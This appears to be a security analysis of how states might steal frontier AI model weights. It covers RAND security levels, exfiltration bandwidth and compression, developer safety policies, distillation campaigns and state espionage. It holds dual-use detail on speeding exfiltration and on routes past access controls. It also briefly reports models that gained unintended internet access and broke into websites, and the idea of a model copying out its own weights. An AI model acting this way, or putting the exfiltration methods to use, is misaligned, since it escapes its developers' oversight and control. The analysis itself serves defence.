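All four readings apply to a defence facing the attacker it was built to stop. None gives the chance that an OC4 or OC5 operation succeeds against a developer at SL2 or SL3. Estimating the chance of state theft requires that figure if developers' defences lag behind the abilities of the states attacking them. The chance of success must be at least as high as it is for the attacker each level was built to stop, since RAND's stronger grades of attacker have all the abilities of the weaker ones. Beyond that, the analyst has to rely on judgement.

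### How long the file takes to leave

The size of a model gives its defender an advantage that few other secrets have. Dean regards restricting fast connections out of data centres as the main challenge in reaching level 3 for weights. The calculation is simple:

copying time = file size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second, a 4-terabyte file takes about nine hours to transfer, so a thief could copy it overnight. If the servers can send out no more than 1 TB a month, an average of about 3 megabits per second, the same file takes four months.

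Those four months give the defender many more chances to notice the theft. The length of Dean's two-month window also matters a lot. The developer would pass the test against this one route every time, because nobody could finish in under two months, but a thief who stayed hidden for another two months would have the complete file.

A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. Each weight in a large model may take 16 bits, and storing it in 4 bits usually reduces the model's ability only slightly. This shrinks the 4 TB file to 1 TB, which the thief can copy out in a month, well within the window. Developers often make compressed versions themselves because they are cheaper to run, so the thief may find one already made. A smaller model of 100 GB would take only three days. To make copying out a 1 TB file take a full year, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 83 GB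 a month.

Dean expects frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink, as automated research finds ways to get the same ability from fewer weights. If that happens, a fixed limit will offer less protection just as the models become more valuable, and the developer will have to keep tightening it to maintain the same delay.

Customers need the outgoing connection too. If 500 million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, a month of answers would fill 60 TB, far above the limit in the example. A large developer would therefore have to set a separate limit for each group of servers, and a thief who controlled ten groups could take a different part of the file from each and finish ten times as fast. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business,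 while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

An output limit also protects only the connection it is applied to. It does not stop someone from carrying a hard drive out of the building or stealing another copy of the weights from less protected machines. Moving a model to a new data centre also requires a fast link, which the developer has to guard separately. An output limit can still be worth having, because it forces a remote thief to stay undetected for weeks or take the added risk of a physical theft.

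### Why research ideas are harder to guard

Limits on file transfers barely protect research ideas. Under a cap of 1 TB a month, a thief could send out Dean's 1-kilobyte secret in about three thousandths of a second.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published an extension of RAND's framework to such ideas, which they call algorithmic insights. They drew mainly on a May 2025 workshop and contributions from 20 experts. They list 44 routes in the same nine categories, and most of the routes come from the earlier study. Six are specific to insights, including threats from former employees, people who draw secrets out of staff in conversation, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. A glimpse of a screen can be enough to steal an insight, but it might help a weight thief with only one step of a long operation.

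A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but an insight may be spread across code, internal documents, messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found little connection between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Some of the most important insights are short enough to explain in conversation. Their experts rated several ways to steal insights as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because they depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and wrongly configured systems.

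The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, and level 4 separates them with encryption. Level 5 adds isolated buildings, bans on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly on-site housing, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules would slow their research. The experts mostly accepted that strong measures were needed and had drawbacks, but disagreed about when the protection was worth it.

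The probability of weight theft depends partly on whether a state would rather steal research secrets. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, algorithmic progress halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state with plenty of chips may gain more from the methods behind that progress than from one finished model, and it can steal them at lower risk. Better protection for weights could therefore push spies towards research secrets. But a spy placed to collect ideas may also learn enough about the company's systems to help with a later attempt to steal the weights.

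### AI tools in attack and defence

AI systems that find and exploit software flaws could make RAND's grades out of date, because the grades are based on people, time and money, and such systems supply skilled labour cheaply. If they made each hacker ten times as productive, a ten-person crime syndicate could do the technical work of a 100-person OC4 team, though it would still lack a state's wiretaps, legal cover and trained agents. States already score 4 or 5 on the routes through software flaws, so they would probably gain mainly by running more operations with the same staff. That would raise the number of attempts in the formula for the annual rate, even if the chance of success per attempt stayed the same.

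RAND marked seven of its 38 routes as likely to change very quickly: tricking employees, cracking passwords and the five AI-specific routes. Its scores date from 2024, when language models were already automating the writing of deceptive emails tailored to their targets.

Defenders can use the same tools on their own source code, which outsiders usually can't see, and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Against states, the greatest benefit may come from reducing their stocks of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND notes that monitoring and a modest number of defensive layers can stop an attacker with two zero-days but may fail against one with 50. The size of a stock follows from a simple relation:

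zero-days held = number found per year × average years each stays secret

RAND research from 2017 estimated a median of five years before an outsider finds such a flaw. A service that found ten flaws a year and kept each for an average of five years would hold about 50. If defenders' AI tools cut that time to six months, the stock would fall to five. If the service's own AI tools also tripled its discoveries, it would hold 15. This example is only illustrative, but it suggests that defenders could gain overall even while attackers find flaws faster. The gain depends on companies installing repairs quickly, but RAND cites attacks that exploited flaws years after a repair was available.

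AI tools also add insider risks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code may reveal restricted material to unauthorized employees, and their level 4 prohibits assistants that run on outside servers. Dean expects automated research to let a leading company cut the number of people with access to its newest secrets from about 2,000 in 2026 to about 100 by the end of 2027. A foreign intelligence service would then have far fewer people to recruit, but the AI systems that replaced the other employees would need much of the same access.

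## How developers protect models at each safety level

Anthropic promises to protect its most capable models from criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but it makes no such promise about a state that tries to steal them. Other leading developers are mostly vaguer about which attackers they expect to stop, so Anthropic's policy is the clearest guide to what a safety level covers.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

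Anthropic activated ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) in May 2025 for models that might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The standard covers both misuse by customers and theft of the weights. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The policy included state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, so the standard does not cover a state that devises a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

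The standard also does not cover insiders recruited by a state. Anthropic's policy at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated the standard, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, seemed more likely to cause this than a theft. The company thought employees added little to the risk because few of them would be able to steal a model.

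This argument is stronger if the thief keeps the file than if the file leaks. A leak would give many people a model without safeguards, and the developer could not fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic excluded state attackers because it thought stopping them would do little to prevent the harm it was worried about, so the exclusion is not evidence that states rarely try to steal models.

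Many of the controls resemble those RAND recommends for SL3. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic said that anyone who wanted access to the weights would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval, and that access would be temporary. Most researchers would use tools that don't let them read the weights. The company also planned to set up fake weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder accessed them. In its May 2025 report on the standard, Anthropic described the measures as protection against non-state attackers.

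ASL-3 still falls short of SL3 on insiders, because it covers only basic insider risk.

### What changed in 2026

Under the old policy, Anthropic could not deploy or store a model that had passed the relevant threshold until ASL-3 safeguards were in place. It had also promised to pause development if it could not meet the requirements of the next level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost but that one company might not be able to reach the higher levels alone. It cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet achievable.

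Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ considerably on protecting model weights.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of biological or chemical weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
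| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate the work of leading research teams | Research into much stronger security, with close monitoring of internal work | Security roughly at SL4 |

Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need SL4 for the second kind of model, but promises only ASL-3 or better itself. It kept a narrower version of the pause. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, it will delay further work until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained.

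Anthropic has also stopped listing the controls that future safety levels would require. It still uses the name ASL-3 for existing protections, but it has not published an ASL-4 standard. Anyone estimating the risk of theft for an "ASL-4 model" therefore has to make their own assumptions about its defences.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, stresses in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection when it rewrote the policy. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now had almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. GovAI's point matters more for the risk of theft over the next few months, because existing controls remain. Over several years the missing commitment matters more, because the company could train a far more valuable model without first improving its security to match.

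Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability, although none of the policy's thresholds concerns hacking. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Fable 5, the generally available version, has the same weights as Mythos 5 and differs only in the filters around it. Someone who copied the Fable 5 file would therefore have Mythos 5 without the filters. Making Mythos 5 invitation-only limits who can use it through Anthropic's service but does not reduce the number of machines that hold its weights.

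### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could create new ones. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development. The security controls for High include layered defences, restricted access and regular outside audits. OpenAI did not link these controls to RAND's scale or say what kind of state operation they should stop.

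OpenAI's April 2025 framework set no security standard for Critical models and said the company would halt further development until it had specified one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 rules, that decision required stronger controls, but outsiders can't tell from the label alone whether those controls would stop an OC4 operation.

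Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version recommends about SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. A company that fully followed the SL2 recommendation could still be exposed to criminal syndicates and states. Google presents the levels as advice to the whole field, partly because one company's security achieves much less if a thief can get a similar model elsewhere.

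Two other US developers have made looser promises. In August 2025 SpaceXAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker. Meta said in February 2025 that it would protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable.

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese developers, appear to have made no public promise to protect unreleased weights against any particular class of attacker. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, describes most known frontier Chinese models as fully open-weight and unprotected. A thief could still gain by stealing a model before its release or one that the company keeps for itself.

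### How practice compares with the promises

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry trying to make SL5 possible. In *Security* (May 2025), she estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work and that others were much further behind. This was her own impression, and no developer had published its level.

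Dean's estimate a month earlier was slightly lower. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for protecting their weights, partly because so many employees could work with the weights, and Google perhaps at level 3. He forecast that the leading US company would stay at level 2 until 2026 and reach level 3 during that year. In his scenario, China steals a model in early 2027, which prompts the company to move to level 4. He expected moving from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months, even with the government treating it as a top priority. China would reach level 5 in late 2027, a few months before the US company, partly because it would have gathered its AI work in one place.

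Both estimates date from spring 2025, before most current models existed, and neither is based on an inspection. They may also be less independent than they look, because Dean and Thiergart know some of the same people and Thiergart cited the AI 2027 scenario in her talk.

The more recent evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which discloses more than its rivals. Its August 2026 Risk Report acknowledged that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, a gap that rud.is considers important. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Machines used for evaluations may be less protected than those that store weights, but an unnoticed outgoing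 connection like this one is what a thief would need to steal weights.

The Risk Report also described unauthorised use, though not theft, of Mythos Preview that came to light in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to the model without filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the tip came from outside the company.

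Business partners add further uncertainty, because developers keep weights in data centres that other companies run. In an online debate about whether Anthropic met its own standard, someone at the company said their impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against every group on its list, including partners' staff who could physically reach the machines but had no permission to use the weights. They also said they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

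This evidence suggests that the leading US developers are between SL2 and SL3 in late 2026, perhaps with some SL4 measures. That range is a judgement based on old estimates and scattered disclosures. It describes a typical developer, and a badly run company with a strong model could be much easier to steal from.

### What an outside audit could show

An auditor with full access could answer several of these questions. They could count the people able to read the weights, check whether the logs cover every machine that holds a copy, and measure how fast data can leave. They could also hire a team to try to steal a dummy file and see whether anyone notices.

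Success by such a team would be more informative than failure. If a team with the resources of a criminal syndicate got the file out, a state presumably could too. But a team with a 26% chance of success per attempt would still fail ten independent attempts in a row about one time in 20, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Those failures would also be evidence only about attackers as capable as the team. An auditor can't test a company against software flaws that only a foreign intelligence service knows about, or reliably identify an employee who uses legitimate access and has not yet stolen anything. Systems also change after the audit, for example when the company moves a model to a new data centre.

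The reviews in Anthropic's current policy are much more limited. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but the policy explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review. Anthropic must get a fuller outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers would need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, but the policy does not require them to test the company's defences. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review sooner. thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

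In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework that counts any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". If a law required companies to report such incidents, more of the thefts they discovered would become known, but undetected thefts would not.

### Attempts to reach SL5

The SL5 Task Force wants US developers to have the option of adopting SL5 by about 2028. Thiergart would prefer to have that option ready in one to two years, because she thinks systems with human-level abilities could arrive by then. Her main technical advice is to make systems radically simpler, since every extra component gives an attacker another way to break in. She also treats the models as possible insider threats, because they might try to copy their own weights out.

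In its first safety roadmap, in February 2026, Anthropic proposed a mock research environment with isolated networks to find out how much extreme security would slow people down. In May it postponed the first results from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security hardening. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), early discussions had also left the company "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

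The October update was more positive. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce some of them. It plans to run inference in isolated environments soon, which may help answer Thiergart's question of whether a company can serve customers at SL5 at all. The project did not concentrate on physical security, and the update gave no figure for the loss of productivity.

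Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up top-level research as soon as early 2027. Its own recommendations call for roughly SL4 security once systems can do this. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by early 2027, but the target date for its broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the planned improvements by that date. It also says it cannot guarantee a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

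A simple calculation shows why developers hesitate to go further. If isolation made research 20% slower, a year's work would take 15 months, and the developer would lose three months of its lead each year. Dean put the US lead over China at about six months. If a theft would wipe out that lead, isolation would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 50 percentage points to save more of the lead than it lost. With a 5% slowdown, the threshold would be about 11 points. These slowdowns are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the harm that a thief could do with the model, which would justify a larger slowdown. The result depends heavily on the loss of productivity, which Anthropic measured but did not publish.

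Government help could reduce that cost. Thiergart argues that companies can reach SL4 largely by themselves but need the government for SL5. Intelligence agencies could test the defences with attack methods that private testers lack, and the government could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given level. In polls that Dean reports, security professionals mostly agreed that SL5 would require government help. They agreed less on how much, though many expected SL5 to need top-priority help and more than six months.

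The main argument against closer government involvement is that AI companies may be unable to work under agencies' secrecy rules. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the industry, which also depends heavily on staff who are not US citizens. She thinks that the strict division of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote site next to a data centre. She therefore favours adapting government methods and inventing new ones where they don't fit. Closer involvement would also give officials easier access to the model weights, which is a drawback for anyone worried about misuse by the developer's own government.

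### Why a higher safety level may not lower the yearly risk

Developers raise a model's safety level because the model can do more dangerous things, and many of those abilities also make it more attractive to a state. When a developer announces the higher level, intelligence services learn which model to target. Better protection reduces the chance that any one attempt succeeds, but states may make more attempts and commit more resources to each.

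Consider two models, with numbers chosen only to show the effect. A state launches an OC4 operation against the less capable one every two years, with a 30% chance of success, so the annual rate is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The more capable model has better defences, which halve that chance to 15%, but the state now tries twice a year. It also launches an OC5 operation every five years, with a 50% chance of success. The annual rate becomes

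2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

The yearly probability of theft rises from 14% to 33% even though the defences have improved. To bring it back to 14%, the developer would have to cut the success rate of each OC4 operation to 2.5%, or defend much better against OC5 operations.

Thefts by a particular attacker could fall if the new level were designed to stop that attacker. Moving from SL3 to SL4 might reduce the success rate of OC4 operations by far more than enough to offset the rise in attempts. There is less reason to expect this from ASL-3, which is designed mainly to stop criminals and ordinary insiders. It could reduce total thefts while increasing the share committed by states, although some controls, such as limits on outgoing data, would still hinder states.

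A state that wants a model with strong hacking skills can choose among several companies, and it may prefer a slightly weaker model that is much easier to steal. Better security at one developer could therefore reduce that developer's risk of theft more than it reduces the risk across the industry.

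## Which states would try: China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and others

The number of theft attempts a developer faces depends on which states want its models. Whether a state tries depends on the skill of its hackers and spies, its motive, the hardware it has to run a stolen model, and what it would lose if the theft became known.

IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that the New York Times interviewed more than 20 former officials, company employees and security experts, and found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. The newspaper found that these spies came from Russia and the Persian Gulf states as well as China. The US counterintelligence agency for defence contractors recorded about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, 7% more than the year before, according to Key4biz's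 *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*. That count covers every kind of technology at companies and universities with security clearances, so it doesn't show how often AI developers are targeted.

Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so three servers, or 24 chips, could hold Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes with some memory to spare. Any state discussed here could probably get 24 chips, legally or not. Serving the public, or running thousands of hacking agents at once, takes many more, and the states differ widely in how many they could get.

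### China's capacity and hardware

China has the strongest hacking record of the states that the US government treats as rivals. In February 2024 US agencies reported that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had had access to some American infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. In August 2026 the NSA and FBI warned about QTFY, another China-linked group, which targets military organisations and critical infrastructure (NSA, 2026). In November the CIA and the office that oversees US intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified system they use to analyse public information. People familiar with the investigation say early signs point to China, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), but no official has named a culprit.

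China also recruits people on a large scale. Ta Nea's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of a CNN investigation, describes a network of fake consultancies that offer work to current and former US officials. The FBI seized 13 of their websites in June 2026, and an analyst at a Washington think tank has found more than 100 others with similar features. China denies the accusations. The network mostly seeks government secrets, but the same approach would work on an AI engineer.

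80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. But ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, so China has enough chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. Its chip shortage is much worse for training, and stealing a model would save it the computing power needed to train one.

### The distillation advisory

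On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among their developers and send requests through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. If an American company blocks one route, their software switches to another. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

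The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which can't be right because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The general accusation has better support. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation campaigns earlier in the year, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic, whose report was the most detailed, attributed more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to three of the companies, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed as busy customers.

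The agencies say the companies acted "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A government may let companies break an American firm's terms of use without being ready to send its own spies to steal the weights. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". None of the six companies immediately responded.

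At least one American company has used distillation too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models. The advisory is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models, but poor evidence that the Chinese state is trying to steal the weights.

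### Phishing aimed at AI experts

Chinese hackers have also targeted people who work on AI policy. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the US security company Proofpoint, describes a July 2026 campaign by a China-aligned group the company calls TA419. The hackers wrote to American experts while posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In February, they had posed as a senior Anthropic employee.

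The first email invited the target to join an invented AI policy committee, for example, or to contribute to a Senate report, and contained no malicious link. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake document-sharing page with a fake login window. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the page passed the password and one-time code on to Microsoft as the victim typed them, so the login succeeded. The hackers could then capture the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in.

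Proofpoint attributes the campaign to China based on the group's malware, infrastructure and choice of targets. *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that one of the recipients was Alex Engler, a former White House official, and that Beijing has long denied cyber espionage. Proofpoint thinks the hackers wanted to follow US policy on AI. Their targets don't hold model weights, so the campaign does not count as an attempt to steal a model.

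In May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people connected to one leading US AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* says the group's targets included OpenAI employees. A successful infection would have been a first step towards the company's internal systems, though nobody has shown that the group wanted weights rather than documents or email.

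TA419's technique would fail against login keys that check the address of the website before they respond. A developer that requires such keys for access to its weights, as Anthropic planned to in 2024, has closed off this route. The hackers could still read the email of an employee who logs in to it with an ordinary password, and learn who has access to the weights.

### The claim that spies are already inside

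Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he was "90% sure" China already had spies in both companies (NDTV, *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*). He argued that China could therefore take American advances whenever it wanted, and that a US lead was worth less than people thought.

聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes that Coxon offered no evidence for his claim that China has planted spies at two major US AI companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon declined to name anyone, said he didn't want a witch hunt and admitted that he was no expert on security procedures, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026). He also said that colleagues talked about spies partly as a joke. His 90%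 confidence is one person's judgement, and he may have known no more than other employees.

The claim could be true even if very few employees were spies. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has 5,000 employees. For a 90% chance that both contain at least one spy, each needs a chance of about 95%. That requires only 0.06% of employees, or about one in 1,700, to be spies. Dean assumed a rate eight times as high among staff with access to important secrets.

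But most employees can't copy the weights. If 100 people at a company can, and spies are no more common among them than elsewhere, there is only a 6% chance that the group includes one. Spies would try to join that group, which would raise the chance, but stricter checks on its members would lower it. The yearly chance of theft could therefore be low even if Coxon is right about the spies.

Triolo's objection matters in practice because many of the industry's top researchers come from China. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that people from China made up 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than Americans did. If the same share applied at the two companies and every spy were among the researchers from China, a ban on hiring from China would still exclude more than 600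 people for each spy it kept out. It also wouldn't stop China from recruiting employees of other nationalities.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI developers are hiring from the US intelligence agencies. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025, according to data from the employment tracker Revelio Labs cited by the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Such investigators may find spies whom background checks missed. Google's security team told one of the company's AI engineers that a woman who had approached him at a gym in New York was very probably a spy, according to Key4biz. A member of the team said that suspected cases of this kind had almost doubled in a year.

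### Russia

Russia's intelligence services are nearly as capable as China's. The US government blames Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds attack and the break-in at Microsoft. Russia is weaker in hardware. Its fastest machine on the public TOP500 list of supercomputers, Yandex's Chervonenkis, dates from 2021 and has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, far too few to train a frontier model.

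Some people conclude that Russia has more reason to steal a frontier model than China does, and traders have bet on a Russian theft in a prediction market. Russia can't train such a model itself, but it could run a stolen one for its spies and hackers. The chips in its Chervonenkis supercomputer alone have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about 127 terabytes in all, which could hold 45 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

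Russia can already download Kimi K3 for free, so stealing the best American model would give it only the difference in capability between the two. Its shortage of chips would also limit how widely it could use either. That shortage would be a strong reason to steal a model if the alternative were training one from scratch, but it is a much weaker reason when a good model is available for free.

Russian operators still seem to want American models. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted covert Russian and Iranian campaigns that used ChatGPT and fake journalists to plant propaganda in foreign media (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Russian operators may have found ChatGPT better than the free models, or just more convenient. A private copy would have some value to them because OpenAI can close their accounts, but propaganda alone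 hardly justifies a year-long operation against a guarded data centre.

Being caught would probably do Russia little further harm, because it already faces heavy Western sanctions over its war in Ukraine. According to Key4biz, US authorities arrested a man in October 2026 who had allegedly followed and intimidated a Palantir employee on Russia's behalf because of the company's support for Ukraine. If the allegation is true, Russia is prepared to take considerable risks to act against American technology companies.

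### North Korea

North Korea gets its citizens into technology companies by having them apply for remote jobs with stolen American identities. The employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. The connection looks domestic to the employer, and the salary goes to the North Korean government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, to eight and a half years in prison for running such a "laptop farm". The scheme had placed workers at more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million.

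Even security companies have hired these workers. In 2024 KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff to recognise fraud, interviewed a software engineer four times by video and hired him. He began loading malware as soon as his laptop arrived. The company noticed the malware quickly and said it had lost no data. In June 2025 the Justice Department described another case, in which someone abroad used a worker's laptop to open restricted files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

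These workers usually want salaries, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code after being discovered and demanded a ransom for it. The same could happen to model weights. A false employee would first have to join the small group of people who can copy the weights, and most jobs open to an unknown remote applicant do not give that access. The scheme also suits smaller companies better than a frontier developer that interviews its researchers in person. A data-labelling firm or a cloud provider could be an easier target and might offer a way into the developer.

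According to the FBI, North Korea's hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so they can carry out a complex operation against a single rich target. A model that finds software flaws would help them find more such targets. North Korea probably has the fewest chips of the states here, but a few dozen would be enough for a small team, and its hackers often work from abroad. It has the least to lose from exposure because most of its trade is already under sanctions.

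### Iran

There is little evidence on whether Iran would try to steal a frontier model. No Iranian attempt to steal model weights is publicly known, and the campaign that OpenAI reported in October used accounts on OpenAI's service.

Iran has shown that it can copy large amounts of data from poorly defended networks. In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with breaking into more than 300 universities and stealing over 31 terabytes of data for the Revolutionary Guards and other clients. That is several times the size of a frontier model, but the thefts took more than four years and relied mostly on professors' stolen passwords. An AI developer at SL2 or SL3 should be a much harder target.

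Like Russia, Iran has few chips and good reason to want better hacking tools. Sanctions leave it little trade to lose, but it has more to fear from military retaliation, since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. An analyst can infer only that Iran would probably use a stolen model if it had one. Iran's low ranking is due as much to missing evidence as to low interest.

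### Israel and the Gulf states

A state can be a close US partner and still spy on American companies. Israel's hackers are among the best in the world, and researchers widely credit Israel and the United States with Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site with no internet connection. Israel has also recruited insiders, including Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who passed it secret documents until his arrest in 1985.

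No public evidence suggests that Israel has tried to steal a model, and it has less reason to than the states above because it can usually buy access. But American companies can withdraw that access, which they couldn't do with a stolen copy. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. However, Israel receives $3.8 billion a year in US military aid, and getting caught would put its closest alliance at risk. Britain and France also have capable intelligence services, but there is even less public evidence about their interest in the weights.

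Saudi Arabia has recruited an insider in Silicon Valley. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent. He had passed on information about the kingdom's critics. The case of the Saudi engineer at OpenAI is much less clear. Amar Ujala reports that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but he has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government.

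The United Arab Emirates has employed former US intelligence staff as hackers, as Reuters revealed in 2019. Both Gulf states are building large data centres, so they could run a stolen model on a scale that Russia could not. But they need US export licences for the chips, and would risk losing those licences by stealing a model that they can already pay to use.

### Why a capable state might wait

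Distillation costs much less than an intelligence operation. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would have cost about $480,000 in total, assuming that each produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million. RAND's upper limit for an OC4 operation is $10 million. This comparison leaves out the cost of training on the answers. The penalty for distillation is also usually just a closed account. But the three agencies advise US companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers, and if this works, Chinese developers will have more to gain from stealing the weights.

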